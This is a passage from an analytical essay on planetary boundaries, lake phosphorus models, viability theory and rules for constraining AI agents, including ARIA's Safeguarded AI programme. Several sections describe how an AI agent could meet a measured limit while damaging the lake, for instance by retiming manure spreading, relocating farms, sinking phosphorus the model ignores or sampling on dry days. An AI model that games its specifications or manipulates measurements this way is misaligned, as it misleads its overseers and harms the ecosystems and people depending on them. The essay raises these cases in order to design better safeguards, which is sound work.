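As at Lough Neagh, warming can make a once-safe phosphorus load unsafe. Suppose a lake can safely take ten tonnes of phosphorus a year at today's temperature, and one tonne less for each degree of warming. Separate limits of two degrees and ten tonnes would allow both at once, although the lake could safely take only eight tonnes at two degrees. Lowering the phosphorus limit to eight tonnes would solve this, but it would also forbid nine tonnes at half a degree of warming, which the lake could safely take.

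On a graph of the two pressures, the safe region has a sloping edge, but a pair of fixed limits forms a rectangle. The rectangle either includes some unsafe combinations or excludes some safe ones. The nine planetary boundaries have the same problem in more dimensions.

*Join the dots on planetary boundary interactions* (Gerten, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) traces the links between the planetary boundaries for fresh water, climate and land. Clearing a forest releases carbon and usually increases river flow, because the vegetation that replaces it returns less water to the air. Where soils dry out, plants grow poorly and absorb less carbon, which adds to warming. Warming changes where forests can grow and makes some soils and rivers drier and others wetter.

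People's responses to environmental change also link the boundaries, so a plan that improves one measure may worsen several others. When farmers irrigate their fields because the climate is hotter, they take water from rivers. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage means growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them. It can lower the carbon dioxide in the air, but on a large scale it needs so much land and water that it pushes the world further past two other boundaries. Cleaning up haze too quickly can speed up warming.

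Gerten and colleagues draw these links from earlier research and don't estimate their strength. Lade, Steffen and colleagues made the main attempt to estimate it in *Human impacts on planetary boundaries amplified by Earth system interactions* (2020). They call the framework's failure to represent interactions a critical shortcoming, and they found evidence for about half of the links that could exist in theory. They provisionally estimate that physical links between the processes account for 31% of the current changes measured against the planetary boundaries, and direct human impacts for 40%. Most of the rest comes from activities that affect several processes at once, such as clearing land. Lade and colleagues conclude that the interactions mostly amplify human impacts and so shrink the safe operating space.

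The current readings already include some of this amplification. The carbon dioxide concentration, for instance, reflects carbon from cleared forests as well as from burning coal. But the readings don't include future effects, and they don't change the limits they are compared with. With seven boundaries crossed, limits that would be safe individually may be too loose in combination. Gerten and colleagues leave open whether the world could tolerate overshooting some of the boundaries.

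### Finer limits and what they cost

The 2015 revision fixed part of the framework by giving each type of forest its own limit, so that temperate forest could no longer make up for lost rainforest. The change is simple, but it requires data on where forests are being cleared, which users don't always have. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries*, a study of how to judge companies against the framework, went back to a single figure of 75% because its model could not handle regional differences.

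The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, set eight limits in the 2023 paper by Rockström, Gupta and colleagues. Several of them apply separately to each river, aquifer or square kilometre. The Commission also asked at what point environmental change causes significant harm to people, such as widespread loss of lives, homes or livelihoods. Where preventing such harm requires a stricter limit than keeping the Earth system stable, the Commission recommends the stricter limit.

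| What the limit covers | Safe and just limit | State reported in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 1.0°C | 1.2°C |
| Largely intact natural land | At least 50–60% of all land | 45–50% |
| Habitat within farmed and built-up land | At least 20–25% of each square kilometre | About a third of such land complies |
| River flow | No more than 20% change in any month | 66% of land complies |
| Groundwater | Yearly drawdown no greater than yearly recharge | 53% of land complies |
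| Surplus farm nitrogen, worldwide | 57 million tonnes a year, plus local limits | 119 million tonnes |
| Surplus farm phosphorus, worldwide | 4.5–9 million tonnes a year, plus local limits | About 10 million tonnes |
| Fine particles in the air | 15 micrograms per cubic metre, plus haze limits | 85% of people breathe more |

Considering harm to people changed the Commission's limits most for climate and air pollution. To keep the Earth system stable, the Commission would have accepted 1.5°C of warming. But at that level, more than 200 million people could face average temperatures that no population has experienced before, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea-level rise. *Governance Architecture for a Safe and Just World* (Gupta, Liverman and colleagues, 2024) adds that a limit designed only for safety can be met regardless of who uses up the allowance.

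This second test protects ecosystems less. The Commission includes justice between species, but expects to achieve it in many domains just by keeping the Earth system stable. Only the local limits would protect a marsh whose loss harmed no people.

These limits require a lot of information. The best limit for a river comes from a study of that river, but most of the world has no such studies, so the Commission used 20% for every river. The habitat rule would require checking tens of millions of squares, and scientists disagree about how much habitat each one needs. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* uses a minimum of 10–25% and reports that between 33% and 60% of farmland falls short of that.

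Adding the identity of species back into a measure also takes a lot of work. For the African assessment, 200 experts each estimated 155 scores on average, or about 31,000 in all. They still had to group most species, and the regional figure of 76% has a margin of 14 percentage points either way.

Interactions are the hardest omission to repair. In *Charting a transformational course toward a safe and just future*, Rockström, Denton and colleagues describe the Commission's plans to model them between 2024 and 2027. Gerten and colleagues point out that many existing models treat the climate as an input, so they cannot show how changes in land and water affect it. In a better model, the safe value of each quantity would depend on the others, so the result would probably not be another list of nine fixed numbers. Very few people could check a limit that a computer recalculated each year from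 eight other quantities, whereas anyone with a gauge and some water samples can check whether the Maumee exceeds 860 tonnes.

### When someone has to draw the edges

Setting limits for smaller areas may again require someone to decide where one ecosystem ends and the next begins, a problem that global totals avoid. A grid seems to avoid it too, because its squares follow latitude and longitude, so nobody has to claim that a marsh ends at the edge of a square.

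The size of the squares still matters. If one square kilometre has 40% habitat and its neighbour has 5%, the second fails a 20% minimum, but the two merged into one area would pass with 22.5%. Larger squares bring the rule closer to the global average that permitted the car park, while very small ones make it absurdly strict, because a minimum for every square metre would forbid footpaths.

The Commission chose one square kilometre because many of the insects that pollinate crops or eat pests fly only a few hundred metres, and only plants on a slope can stop that slope from eroding. The right scale for phosphorus in Lake Erie is the whole watershed, and for carbon dioxide it is the whole atmosphere. In cases like these, an ecologist can often find the right scale by asking how far the harm travels, without first deciding what counts as an ecosystem.

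Limits that differ between kinds of place require edges between them. The forest limits require a line between temperate and tropical forest, even on a map with cells half a degree across. The African index depends on which species belong in each patch, so Clements and colleagues used existing maps of ecoregions. For the plants, lead experts proposed the region's major biomes and other participants helped to refine them. Even the Commission's habitat rule rises to 50% on steep or easily eroded land, so someone has to identify that land. European countries also have to identify where ecosystems lie when they set pollution limits for individual ecosystems. A rule that varies by ecosystem needs these edges at any resolution, whereas a uniform rule can be applied at a very fine resolution without them.

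Such edges can be much less precise than a membrane. If a map puts a strip of grassland on the wrong side of a line, the averages on both sides change slightly, and the limits remain mostly effective. A membrane constraint depends more heavily on its edge, because the edge determines which actions count as breaking in.

Imprecise ecosystem boundaries are a bigger risk when the person drawing them wants a particular answer. Suppose the minimum is 60% and an ecosystem stands at 37%. Combining it with an equal area at 92% gives an average of 64.5%, so the damaged ecosystem no longer counts as a breach. A developer who wanted to clear the rest of it would have good reason to prefer the larger unit.

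## Turning a limit on the Earth's state into a constraint on an agent

Even a well-drawn limit, such as "keep the lake's phosphorus below 0.5", restricts the lake's state without specifying which actions an agent may take. Next year's state depends on both this year's action and what the lake already contains, so an agent that checks only whether the lake meets the limit today can obey it for half a century and still ruin the lake.

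### A lake that meets its limit and is already lost

Researchers often describe a shallow lake with a single equation for the phosphorus in its water. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), which uses the lake to test planning software, gives the general form. With commonly used constants, and without the random inflow that the full version includes, it is:

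X(t+1) = X(t) + a + X(t)²/(1 + X(t)²) − 0.42 X(t)

X is the phosphorus in the water in year t, in scaled units, and a is the amount people add that year. The fraction is the phosphorus that the lake recycles from its mud. It is tiny in a clean lake, climbs steeply as X grows and levels off at 1. The last term is the 42% of the phosphorus in the water that flows out or settles each year.

Suppose first that people can cut the load to zero. The phosphorus then holds steady where recycling equals removal, so X²/(1+X²) = 0.42X. One solution is X = 0. Dividing by X and rearranging gives 0.42X² − X + 0.42 = 0, whose solutions are about 0.54 and 1.84. Below 0.54, removal exceeds recycling and the phosphorus falls towards zero. Between 0.54 and 1.84, recycling exceeds removal and the phosphorus climbs towards 1.84 even with no load. So people can still save the lake if its phosphorus is below 0.54.

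Few watersheds can cut their load to zero, because soils keep leaking old fertiliser. If the load cannot fall below 0.03, the lake balances where 0.03 + X²/(1+X²) = 0.42X. At X = 0.40, the gains (0.030 + 0.138) equal the loss (0.168), so the point of no return is about 0.40 instead of 0.54. A lake with this load that starts below 0.40 settles at a lower balance point, 0.09.

A heavier load moves the two balance points closer together. The load that would hold the lake steady at a given X is a = 0.42X − X²/(1+X²). In clear water, this load peaks at about 0.046, when X ≈ 0.23. Under any larger constant load, phosphorus rises every year, so no clear-water state persists.

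Now suppose that the limit is 0.5, the lake is at 0.45 and the load cannot fall below 0.03. The lake meets its limit, but the farmers can no longer keep it there. Even at the minimum load, it gains 0.198 in a year and loses 0.189, so it rises to 0.459. It rises faster each year until it passes 0.5 in the fourth, and it ends up near 1.96.

A lake can get into this position slowly. If it starts with no phosphorus and receives a constant load of 0.05, its phosphorus stays below the limit of 0.5 for 51 years. Cutting the load to 0.03 would still save the lake after 47 years, when phosphorus is at 0.395, but not after 48 years, when it is at 0.414. A regulator who waited until phosphorus exceeded the limit would act about four years too late.

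### Safe, manageable, recoverable and lost

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, deals with this kind of problem. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some available course of action keeps the system within its constraints for ever. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, write it as:

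Viab(Y) = { y₀ in Y : some solution q has q(0) = y₀ and stays in Y at all later times }

Y is the set of acceptable states, and a solution is a path that the system can follow under some choice of actions. A state is in the kernel if at least one path from it never leaves Y. In the lake with a limit of 0.5, the kernel runs from 0 to 0.5 if people can cut the load to zero, but only from 0 to 0.40 if the minimum load is 0.03. If the minimum load is above 0.046, the kernel is empty.

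The kernel turns a limit on the lake into a constraint on an agent. The agent may choose any load that leaves the lake inside the kernel next year. With a minimum load of 0.03, the agent may allow up to 0.14 in a single year when the lake is at 0.30, but only 0.042 when it is at 0.39. The agent has to keep the lake from rising above 0.40, so the limit of 0.5 never enters the calculation.

How fast people can change their behaviour also matters. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, model a lake whose farmers can raise or lower their phosphorus load only gradually. They draw the kernel on a graph of this load against the phosphorus in the lake. In some states outside the kernel, the water is still clear, but the farmers can no longer keep it clear even with their greatest effort. People can then accept a dirtier lake,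 agree to stronger measures than they had been willing to take, or alter the lake itself.

Their minimum load is also a choice. The farmers and officials in the example want to keep farming, so they also count too little phosphorus input as unacceptable. A lake at 0.45 may be lost only because people refuse to cut the load below 0.03. An agent that takes the minimum as given could report that nobody can save the lake, when saving it is possible but would close the farms.

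*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) adds a distinction between what happens by default and what happens under management. It pictures humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark places. In a "shelter", the boat can drift forever and stay in the sun. In other places, the crew can stay in the sun only by rowing, and below some rapids no amount of rowing will bring the boat back.

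The lake has similar regions. The table assumes a limit of 0.5 and a usual load of 0.04.

| Condition of the lake | If the load can fall to 0 | If it can fall only to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe by default: meets the limit for ever at the usual load | Below 0.33 | Below 0.33 |
| Safe only with management: cuts can keep it within the limit | 0.33–0.50 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Recoverable: over the limit, but cuts can bring it back | 0.50–0.54 | None |
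| Lost: no available cut stops it turning murky for good | Above 0.54 | Above 0.40 |

Management of this lake can be temporary. If phosphorus is at 0.38, the farmers need to hold the load at 0.03 only until phosphorus falls below 0.33. If the usual load were 0.05, the lake would have no shelter, and they would have to hold the load down forever. Heitzig and colleagues call such a place a backwater. Their example is a "machine world" in which people control nature in minute detail and can never stop. An AI could keep an ecosystem within every limit this way, but the ecosystem would then fail if the AI failed.

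Something similar can happen with the planet's carbon. Heitzig and colleagues applied their method to a simple model that divides a fixed stock of carbon between air, land and sea. People remove carbon from the land at a rate that management can halve. A state is acceptable if the air and sea hold little enough carbon and the land holds enough. From some acceptable states, a breach is unavoidable at either rate. The system would probably cross the climate limit, then the limit for life on land, before returning to an acceptable state. Heitzig and colleagues chose their numbers fairly arbitrarily, so the exercise shows that such states can exist but doesn't show that we are in one.

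Calling a state "recoverable" can also be too reassuring. In a version of the same model, Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, found paths on which the land loses nearly all its carbon, stays a desert for a long time and eventually turns green again. They point out that civilisation would collapse in the meantime, after which the model would no longer apply. Their alternative measure, survivability, is the share of starting states from which the system never enters the desert state.

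### When the limit is already broken

The rule "keep x at or below L from now on" cannot be satisfied if x is already above L, as it is for seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Even stopping all activity or carrying out the best conceivable clean-up would break the rule, because x would still start above L.

An agent that treated all nine limits as absolute would therefore have no permitted option, even doing nothing, and no reason to prefer a smaller breach to a larger one. A real planning program would either stop with an error or fall back on a secondary rule. That rule would then govern everything the agent did, though the designers may have given it little thought.

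Viability theory also deals with reaching a target set of states, rather than staying inside one. The target's capture basin is the set of states from which some course of action reaches it in finite time. An agent could have the task of bringing nitrogen use below 62 million tonnes and keeping it there. But a finite time can be very long, and an agent with a profitable use for nitrogen would put off the cuts for as long as the target remained reachable. Even with a deadline, it could delay the cuts as long as it could still finish on time. Delay is especially dangerous where the system has a tipping point, because a small error in the agent's forecast then makes the target unreachable.

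### Four rules an agent could follow

What an agent needs is a rule that still distinguishes better actions from worse ones when the limit is already broken. Four candidates are:

- **Never add to the excess.** While x is above the limit, the agent does nothing that raises it.
- **Do no worse than inaction.** The agent keeps x no higher than it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
- **Stay within a budget.** The agent keeps its own contributions over some period below a fixed total.
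- **Move back at a minimum rate.** The excess shrinks by at least a fixed share each year.

**Never adding to the excess** permits an agent to keep contributing as much as it does now for ever. A company responsible for part of today's 165 million tonnes of nitrogen would comply by using the same amount every year. The rule also permits an agent to let a lake die. If the lake's phosphorus is at 0.52 and other people's farms add 0.03 a year, the level will keep rising. An agent that adds nothing obeys the rule, even if it could easily have persuaded those farms to stop in time. The rule doesn't apply below the limit, so an agent may raise a lake's phosphorus to 0.5 and lose the lake.

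It also forbids some useful projects. Building a wind farm takes steel and concrete, whose production emits carbon dioxide, and dredging a lake stirs up phosphorus before removing it. One could let the agent count the later reductions, but then someone has to set a deadline for those reductions and trust the forecast that they will meet it.

An advantage of **doing no worse than inaction** is that an agent can always comply by doing nothing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for an AI programme that the British research agency ARIA funds, uses this comparison. It gives an example specification that limits the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

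Applied to the Earth, this allows an agent to contribute to any damage that was coming anyway. If a lake is certain to turn murky and the specification counts only whether it does, the agent may add any amount of phosphorus. Comparing each year's phosphorus level with the level under inaction would prevent this, but the agent could still clean a lake whose phosphorus was heading for 1.96, sell farms the right to pollute it again, and never exceed the level under inaction. The limit no longer constrains the agent, because the agent is compared only with a world in which people have already crossed it.

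Inaction is also hard to define for a system that already buys fertiliser for a thousand farms. If it means placing no more orders, crops may fail, but if it means letting standing orders continue, it includes all the pollution those orders cause.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein make a related proposal to compare the world with the AI switched on to one in which it was never switched on, using many coarse variables, and penalise the AI for the difference. Planetary control variables are similarly coarse. But a low-impact penalty counts any change, so an AI that cleaned up Lake Erie would be penalised, as would one that polluted it. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss ways to allow wanted effects, and restoring an ecosystem would need one of them.

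**A budget** is the easiest of these rules to check, since it concerns what the agent itself does. It also has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process. This describes an agent that chooses an action at each step, receives a reward and incurs a cost, and moves to a new state with some probability. The agent maximises its expected total reward subject to a cap on its expected total cost:

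maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c the cost, d the budget, E an average over possible futures and γ a discount factor that makes later steps count for less.

Averaging the load over possible futures and discounting later loads both permit damage. Suppose the expected yearly load is capped at 0.04, which a clean lake can withstand indefinitely. A plan that leads to a constant load of 0.02 in half of all futures and 0.06 in the other half meets the cap, but the lake turns murky in the futures with a load of 0.06. At a discount of 5% a year, a tonne of phosphorus released in 50 years counts for less than a tenth of a tonne released today, so the agent's best plan may be to pollute late.

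Timing matters even without chance or discounting. Suppose an agent has a budget of 0.4 per decade. If it uses 0.04 a year, the lake settles at 0.14. If it instead uses all 0.4 in the first year of each decade and nothing in the other nine, the lake jumps from 0.14 to 0.50, falls back to 0.31 by the end of the decade and then jumps to 0.66, from which it can't recover.

*Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) maps this effect for a similar lake, which rests at 50 units of phosphorus and tips at 100. If the lake has a long time to recover between pulses, it can absorb nearly 50 units at once. More frequent pulses have to be smaller. A good budget therefore limits each pulse as well as the total. It also has to be revised regularly, because a load of 0.04 is harmless in a lake at 0.30 and ruinous in one at 0.35.

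**Moving back at a minimum rate** is the only one of the four rules that always requires improvement when the limit is broken. Engineers who keep robots away from obstacles use a version of it called a control barrier function. They define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as h = L − x, and require that:

ḣ ≥ −αh

The dot means the rate of change, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. On the safe side, h may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h nears zero, so the agent must approach the limit more and more slowly. On the unsafe side, h is negative and −αh is positive, so h must rise, and the excess shrinks at a proportional rate of at least α per year.

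For nitrogen, the excess is 103 million tonnes. With α at 5% a year, use would have to fall by about 5 million tonnes in the first year. The excess would halve in about 14 years, but about 8 million tonnes would remain after 50 years. A lingering excess is tolerable for nitrogen, where harm rises gradually, but much less so for carbon dioxide if an ice sheet could tip at any concentration above 350 parts per million.

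The opposite problem is that the required rate may be impossible. Carbon dioxide is 76 parts per million above its limit and rising by about 3 a year. Cutting that excess by 5% would mean a fall of 3.8 parts per million in the first year. Land and sea take up roughly half of what people emit, so even ending all human emissions would lower the level by only about 3. A single agent could do far less, and its fair share of the reduction is a separate question.

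The rule can also fail on the safe side of the limit. With h = 0.5 − X and α = 0.1, a lake at 0.43 may rise by 0.007 in a year. The minimum load of 0.03 raises it by only 0.005, so the agent complies. The next year, no available load satisfies the rule. Even at 0.43, no choice of loads could have kept the lake within the limit. Engineers avoid this by choosing an h that leaves at least one permitted action in every safe state. In this lake, h = 0.40 − X would do, but finding the 0.40 requires first computing the viability kernel.

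The rule also doesn't restrict how the agent reduces the excess. The agent could lower carbon dioxide by growing bioenergy crops, which would use more land and fresh water. Applying a minimum rate to every limit at once rules this out, but it may then be impossible to meet all the rates together.

For limits that people have already crossed, the minimum rate seems the best of the four, if recovery is still possible. A budget, though, is easier for an agent to follow and for others to check. Someone could combine the two by recalculating the budget each year from the lake's state and the required rate. Comparing the agent's plan with inaction would still be a useful additional test, because an agent should need a very good reason for a plan that is worse than doing nothing.

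### A rule is only as good as its model

Every forward-looking rule depends on a world model, a description of how the system responds to what people do. Small errors in this model can shift the point of no return substantially. If the lake loses 40% of its phosphorus each year instead of 42%, the point of no return at a load of 0.03 drops from 0.40 to 0.36, and the highest load at which the water can stay clear drops from 0.046 to 0.042. A lake at 0.38 is then safe with management under the 42% model but lost under the 40% model.

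Measurements often can't settle which model is right. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling* assumes that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the values of the removal rate, the steepness of recycling and the typical natural inflow. The form of the equation is also in doubt. A fuller model in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) adds a second equation for the phosphorus stored in the mud. In the one-equation model, two lakes with equally clean water are identical, even if one has decades of fertiliser built up in its mud and will take far longer to recover.

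An agent can't safely find the tipping point by experiment. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) studies someone who draws down a reserve without knowing the level at which it will collapse. As long as the reserve stays above its previous minimum, that person runs no immediate risk but learns nothing new about where the tipping point is. Similarly, if a lake hasn't collapsed at a phosphorus level of 0.35, we learn little about whether it would collapse at 0.36 until it reaches that level. Slower recovery from small disturbances may give some warning, but it probably won't show exactly where the tipping point is.

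One response is to trust only what all plausible models agree on. Alvarez and colleagues suppose that farmers and officials agree on the measurements but have different models of the lake, which they may prefer to disclose only to a trusted third party. The researchers look for the guaranteed viability kernel, the states from which the group can keep the lake acceptable whichever model is right. If the group disagrees over whether the lake loses 40% or 45% of its phosphorus a year, the kernel at a minimum load of 0.03 ends at 0.36. Under the 45% model alone it would end at 0.47, so farmers who believe the higher figure would face a stricter limit than their own model implies.

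Computing a kernel for the whole Earth would be much harder. Kittel and colleagues divide the range of possible states into a grid, and they applied this method to a model with three variables: carbon in the air, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. A grid for nine variables with 100 levels each would have a billion billion cells. Hellmann and colleagues can estimate survivability for much larger systems, such as power grids, by sampling starting states at random. But their method estimates how often a system stays safe when nobody intervenes, and an agent needs to know what intervention would keep the system safe.

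### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* develops his earlier scheme for checking an AI's plans against a world model. It would require an AI to prove that it will respect such a constraint. A specification states which outcomes the AI must avoid in that model, and with what probability. A certificate is a proof, checkable by a small, trusted program, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. AI systems may help write the model, the specification and the proof, but teams of people audit the model because the proof assumes that the model is correct.

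For the lake, the model could be the phosphorus equation with a range of removal rates. The specification might require that the chance of passing 0.36 within 50 years stay below 1%. An AI planning to change the fertiliser orders of a thousand farms would have to supply a proof that its plan meets the specification. While the plan ran, a monitor would compare measurements with the model and raise an alarm if they diverged.

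Dalrymple also calls for a backup policy that takes over when the checker cannot verify the main one. The obvious backup for the farms is to cut the load to its minimum. This works only if the switch happens while the lake is still inside the viability kernel, so switching when the lake reaches 0.5 would be too late.

Dalrymple wanted to begin in fields where scientists broadly agree on how the system works, can measure it in enough detail, and can predict it without small differences in its starting state overwhelming the prediction. Electricity grids come much closer to meeting these criteria than lakes do, so ecosystems were not a natural first application. His list of possible applications included climate and weather prediction but no ecosystem.

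The programme has since moved further from the natural world. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

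Ammann's 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI* gives another reason for the change. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so the programme concentrates on tools that make society more resilient. It moved £18 million from machine learning to those tools and will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a total budget of £59 million and a call for applications for cybersecurity work.

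Ammann mentions ecological and biodiversity modelling as a later frontier, where the aim would be models that people can inspect and combine, rather than AI systems certified to act on their own. Because cause and effect in ecosystems are so uncertain, she suggests that checkers may have to test whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. Among her possible applications, the closest to lake management is running water and wastewater works. Certifying a limit on an AI's effect on Lake Erie would therefore mean adapting tools that ARIA is building mainly for software.

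### Meeting the measure and damaging the lake

Dalrymple argued in the interview that proofs are harder to cheat than tests, because a program may pass a set of tests by exploiting their gaps, while a proof must cover every case. However, the proof covers only the cases in the model and only the quantities that the specification names. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully.

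A specification for an ecosystem usually names a control variable, because people can measure it. An agent that profits from fertiliser will look for the cheapest way to keep the measured value within its limit, and that may do nothing for the lake. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The 860-tonne limit for the Maumee covers March to July, so the agent could time its manure spreading to shift some of the runoff into other months. It could also move the most polluting farms to a river that drains into the same lake but has no limit.

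Treating the lake offers another loophole. Certain chemicals bind phosphorus and sink it into the mud, which may be a good treatment if the phosphorus stays there. But in a model without a variable for the mud, sinking phosphorus is the same as removing it. The agent could then sink a little more each year, with a valid proof that the lake was safe, until a storm or a lack of oxygen released the phosphorus.

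The planetary control variables have similar gaps:

- The fertiliser limit for phosphorus counts only mined phosphorus, so an agent could replace it with manure, which feeds algae just as well.
- An agent could keep the extinction rate at zero by holding the last few animals of each species in zoos.
- Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would reduce radiative forcing while carbon dioxide went on acidifying the sea.

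Scientists chose these variables because they track the damage reasonably well when people behave as they usually do. A farmer who buys less fertiliser normally loses less phosphorus. This link may not hold for plans that nobody has tried, and a capable agent searches through many of them. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

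An agent could also interfere with the measurement. Phosphorus runs off fields mainly in storms, so an agent that chose when to take water samples could choose dry days. Dalrymple's monitor would miss this if the readings agreed with the model. Someone other than the agent therefore has to take the samples, at times the agent can't predict.

Measuring the response variable as well, such as the amount of algae or the oxygen in the deep water, makes cheating harder, because manure left out of the fertiliser statistics still turns the water green. But the response can come late. At 0.45, with a minimum load of 0.03, the water is still clear and the fish are still alive, so an inspector who checked only the water and the fish would find nothing wrong.

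## Dividing one limit among many actors

Even a perfect measurement of a lake's phosphorus would not show who had ruined the lake. The lake described earlier can stay clear under a yearly load of up to about 0.046. If a hundred farms each add 0.0004, the total is 0.04 and the water stays clear indefinitely. If each farm adds 0.0005, the total is 0.05. The phosphorus then climbs, passing 0.5 after about 46 years, and eventually turns the lake murky.

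If any one farm had stayed at its old load, the total would still have been 0.0499 and the lake would still have turned murky. At least 37 farms would have had to stay at the old load to save it, so each farmer can truthfully say that the lake would have been lost even without his increase.

A membrane constraint avoids this problem, because anyone who drills a hole in a cell breaks the rule regardless of what others do. When a total exceeds its limit, we know only that the hundred farmers exceeded it together. One response is to argue that each farmer still does wrong, because of the harm his phosphorus might cause. Another is to give each farmer a share of the limit, so that anyone who exceeds his share breaks a rule.

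### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, a philosophical defence of judging acts by their results, Kagan (2011) imagines a fishing village beside a small lake. One extra fish does not affect whether the stock can replace itself, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the stock crashes. Kagan answers that one of those fish must trigger the crash, and no villager knows whether it will be his. If n villagers each take an extra fish and are equally likely to trigger the crash, each has a 1/n chance of causing the whole harm, B, so his expected harm is B/n. Since B outweighs the villagers' total gain, g, each villager's expected harm also outweighs his own gain of g/n, so he should not take the fish.

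The farms fit this pattern if they raise their loads one at a time. The lake can just withstand the 63rd increase, which brings the total to 0.0463, but not the 64th, which brings it to 0.0464. Suppose a farmer considers every number of increases among the others, from none to 99, equally likely. His own increase then has a 1% chance of being the one that tips the lake. If a murky lake would cost the region €10 million, his extra phosphorus has an expected cost of €100,000, which is surely more than it earns him.

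This result depends heavily on what he believes about his neighbours. If he thinks each of the other 99 has an independent 90% chance of raising the load, the chance that exactly 63 do so is less than one in 100 billion, and his expected cost is a tiny fraction of a cent. So the argument gives a farmer the least reason to hold back where nearly everyone else is already polluting. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues more generally, against Kagan, that one act's expected effect need not equal the average effect of all such acts.

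The calculation so far covers whether the lake turns murky but not when. If one farm stays at 0.0004 while the other 99 pollute, the lake passes 0.5 about ten months later than if all 100 polluted. If clear water is worth €1 million a year to the region, that farm's restraint eventually brings a benefit of about €800,000, but the farmer has to keep it up for 46 years. If the same total pollution came from a million small farms, one farm's restraint would delay the change by about 45 minutes.

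Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses this kind of delay using the example of driving. If one car trip takes the atmosphere past a threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later without it. She accepts that a single trip could still matter if the world's emissions peaked exactly at a threshold and then fell, but considers this highly unlikely.

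Philosophers disagree about whether a difference that nobody could notice counts at all. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. He concedes that the argument from small chances doesn't work if no switch triggers anything, and that such cases need a more complicated answer. According to Spiekermann's *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), Kagan holds that small contributions must always meet a threshold somewhere, while Nefsky thinks Kagan dismissed too quickly the possibility that no single step adds any pain. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that some acts have no chance of making a difference.

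Her objection seems strongest where the harm consists in how someone feels. Much ecological damage is different, because a fish either suffocates or survives, so at some point one more kilogram of phosphorus kills one more fish. For ecosystems, the tiny probabilities are probably a bigger problem for Kagan than the imperceptible differences.

Nefsky also argues that judging each act by its expected harm gives bad results even if the probabilities are large enough. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives an SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives can produce the same emissions and the same expected harm as one of Green's. If that harm is too small to outweigh an afternoon's pleasure, then Lavish does nothing wrong all year, but if it is large enough, then Green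 shouldn't drive to the woods either.

Nefsky herself thinks people have a duty to refrain enough of the time, which one can judge only from their choices over a long period. In practice this resembles a budget. A budget would easily distinguish Lavish from Green, but somebody has to decide how large it is.

### Giving each farm a share

If each of the hundred farms has a share of 0.0004, a farm that adds 0.0005 has broken a rule, and an inspector can detect this without knowing what the other 99 did.

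Kagan rejects measuring the effect of one person's act as a share of what the group achieves. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each is credited with five lives, the fifth person would be justified in joining the rescue instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die. The objection is sound, but a regulator who divides a lake's phosphorus limit into shares needn't claim that they measure anyone's effect on the lake. The shares only have to add up to a safe total and be easy to check.

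A farmer may still ask why he should keep to his share if whether the lake stays clear doesn't depend on him. The usual answer is that it would be unfair to leave the effort to others. Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that appeals to fairness don't apply unless the act could itself play a significant part in bringing about the outcome. A regulator who sets the load for all hundred farms is in a different position, because that choice decides whether the lake stays clear. The same is true of a company whose software orders their fertiliser.

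Setting each actor's share of a planetary boundary is as much a political matter as a scientific one. The European Environment Agency (EEA) tried to work out Europe's share of several boundaries. Its report *Is Europe living within the limits of our planet?* concludes that any such division requires choices about fairness, and notes that earlier studies had mostly assumed equal rights for everyone on Earth. The EEA also considered people's needs, the right to development, national sovereignty and countries' capability.

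How a limit is divided matters a great deal. The planetary boundary for nitrogen, for example, is 62 million tonnes a year. The world uses 165 million tonnes, so it has to cut 103 million. Two imaginary countries have 100 million people each. The rich one uses 4 million tonnes and earns 5% of the world's income, while the poor one uses half a million tonnes and earns 0.2%. If the boundary were divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, each person's share would be about 7.5 kilograms a year.

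| Rule | Rich country (million tonnes) | Poor country (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Use today | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal share per head | 0.75 | 0.75 |
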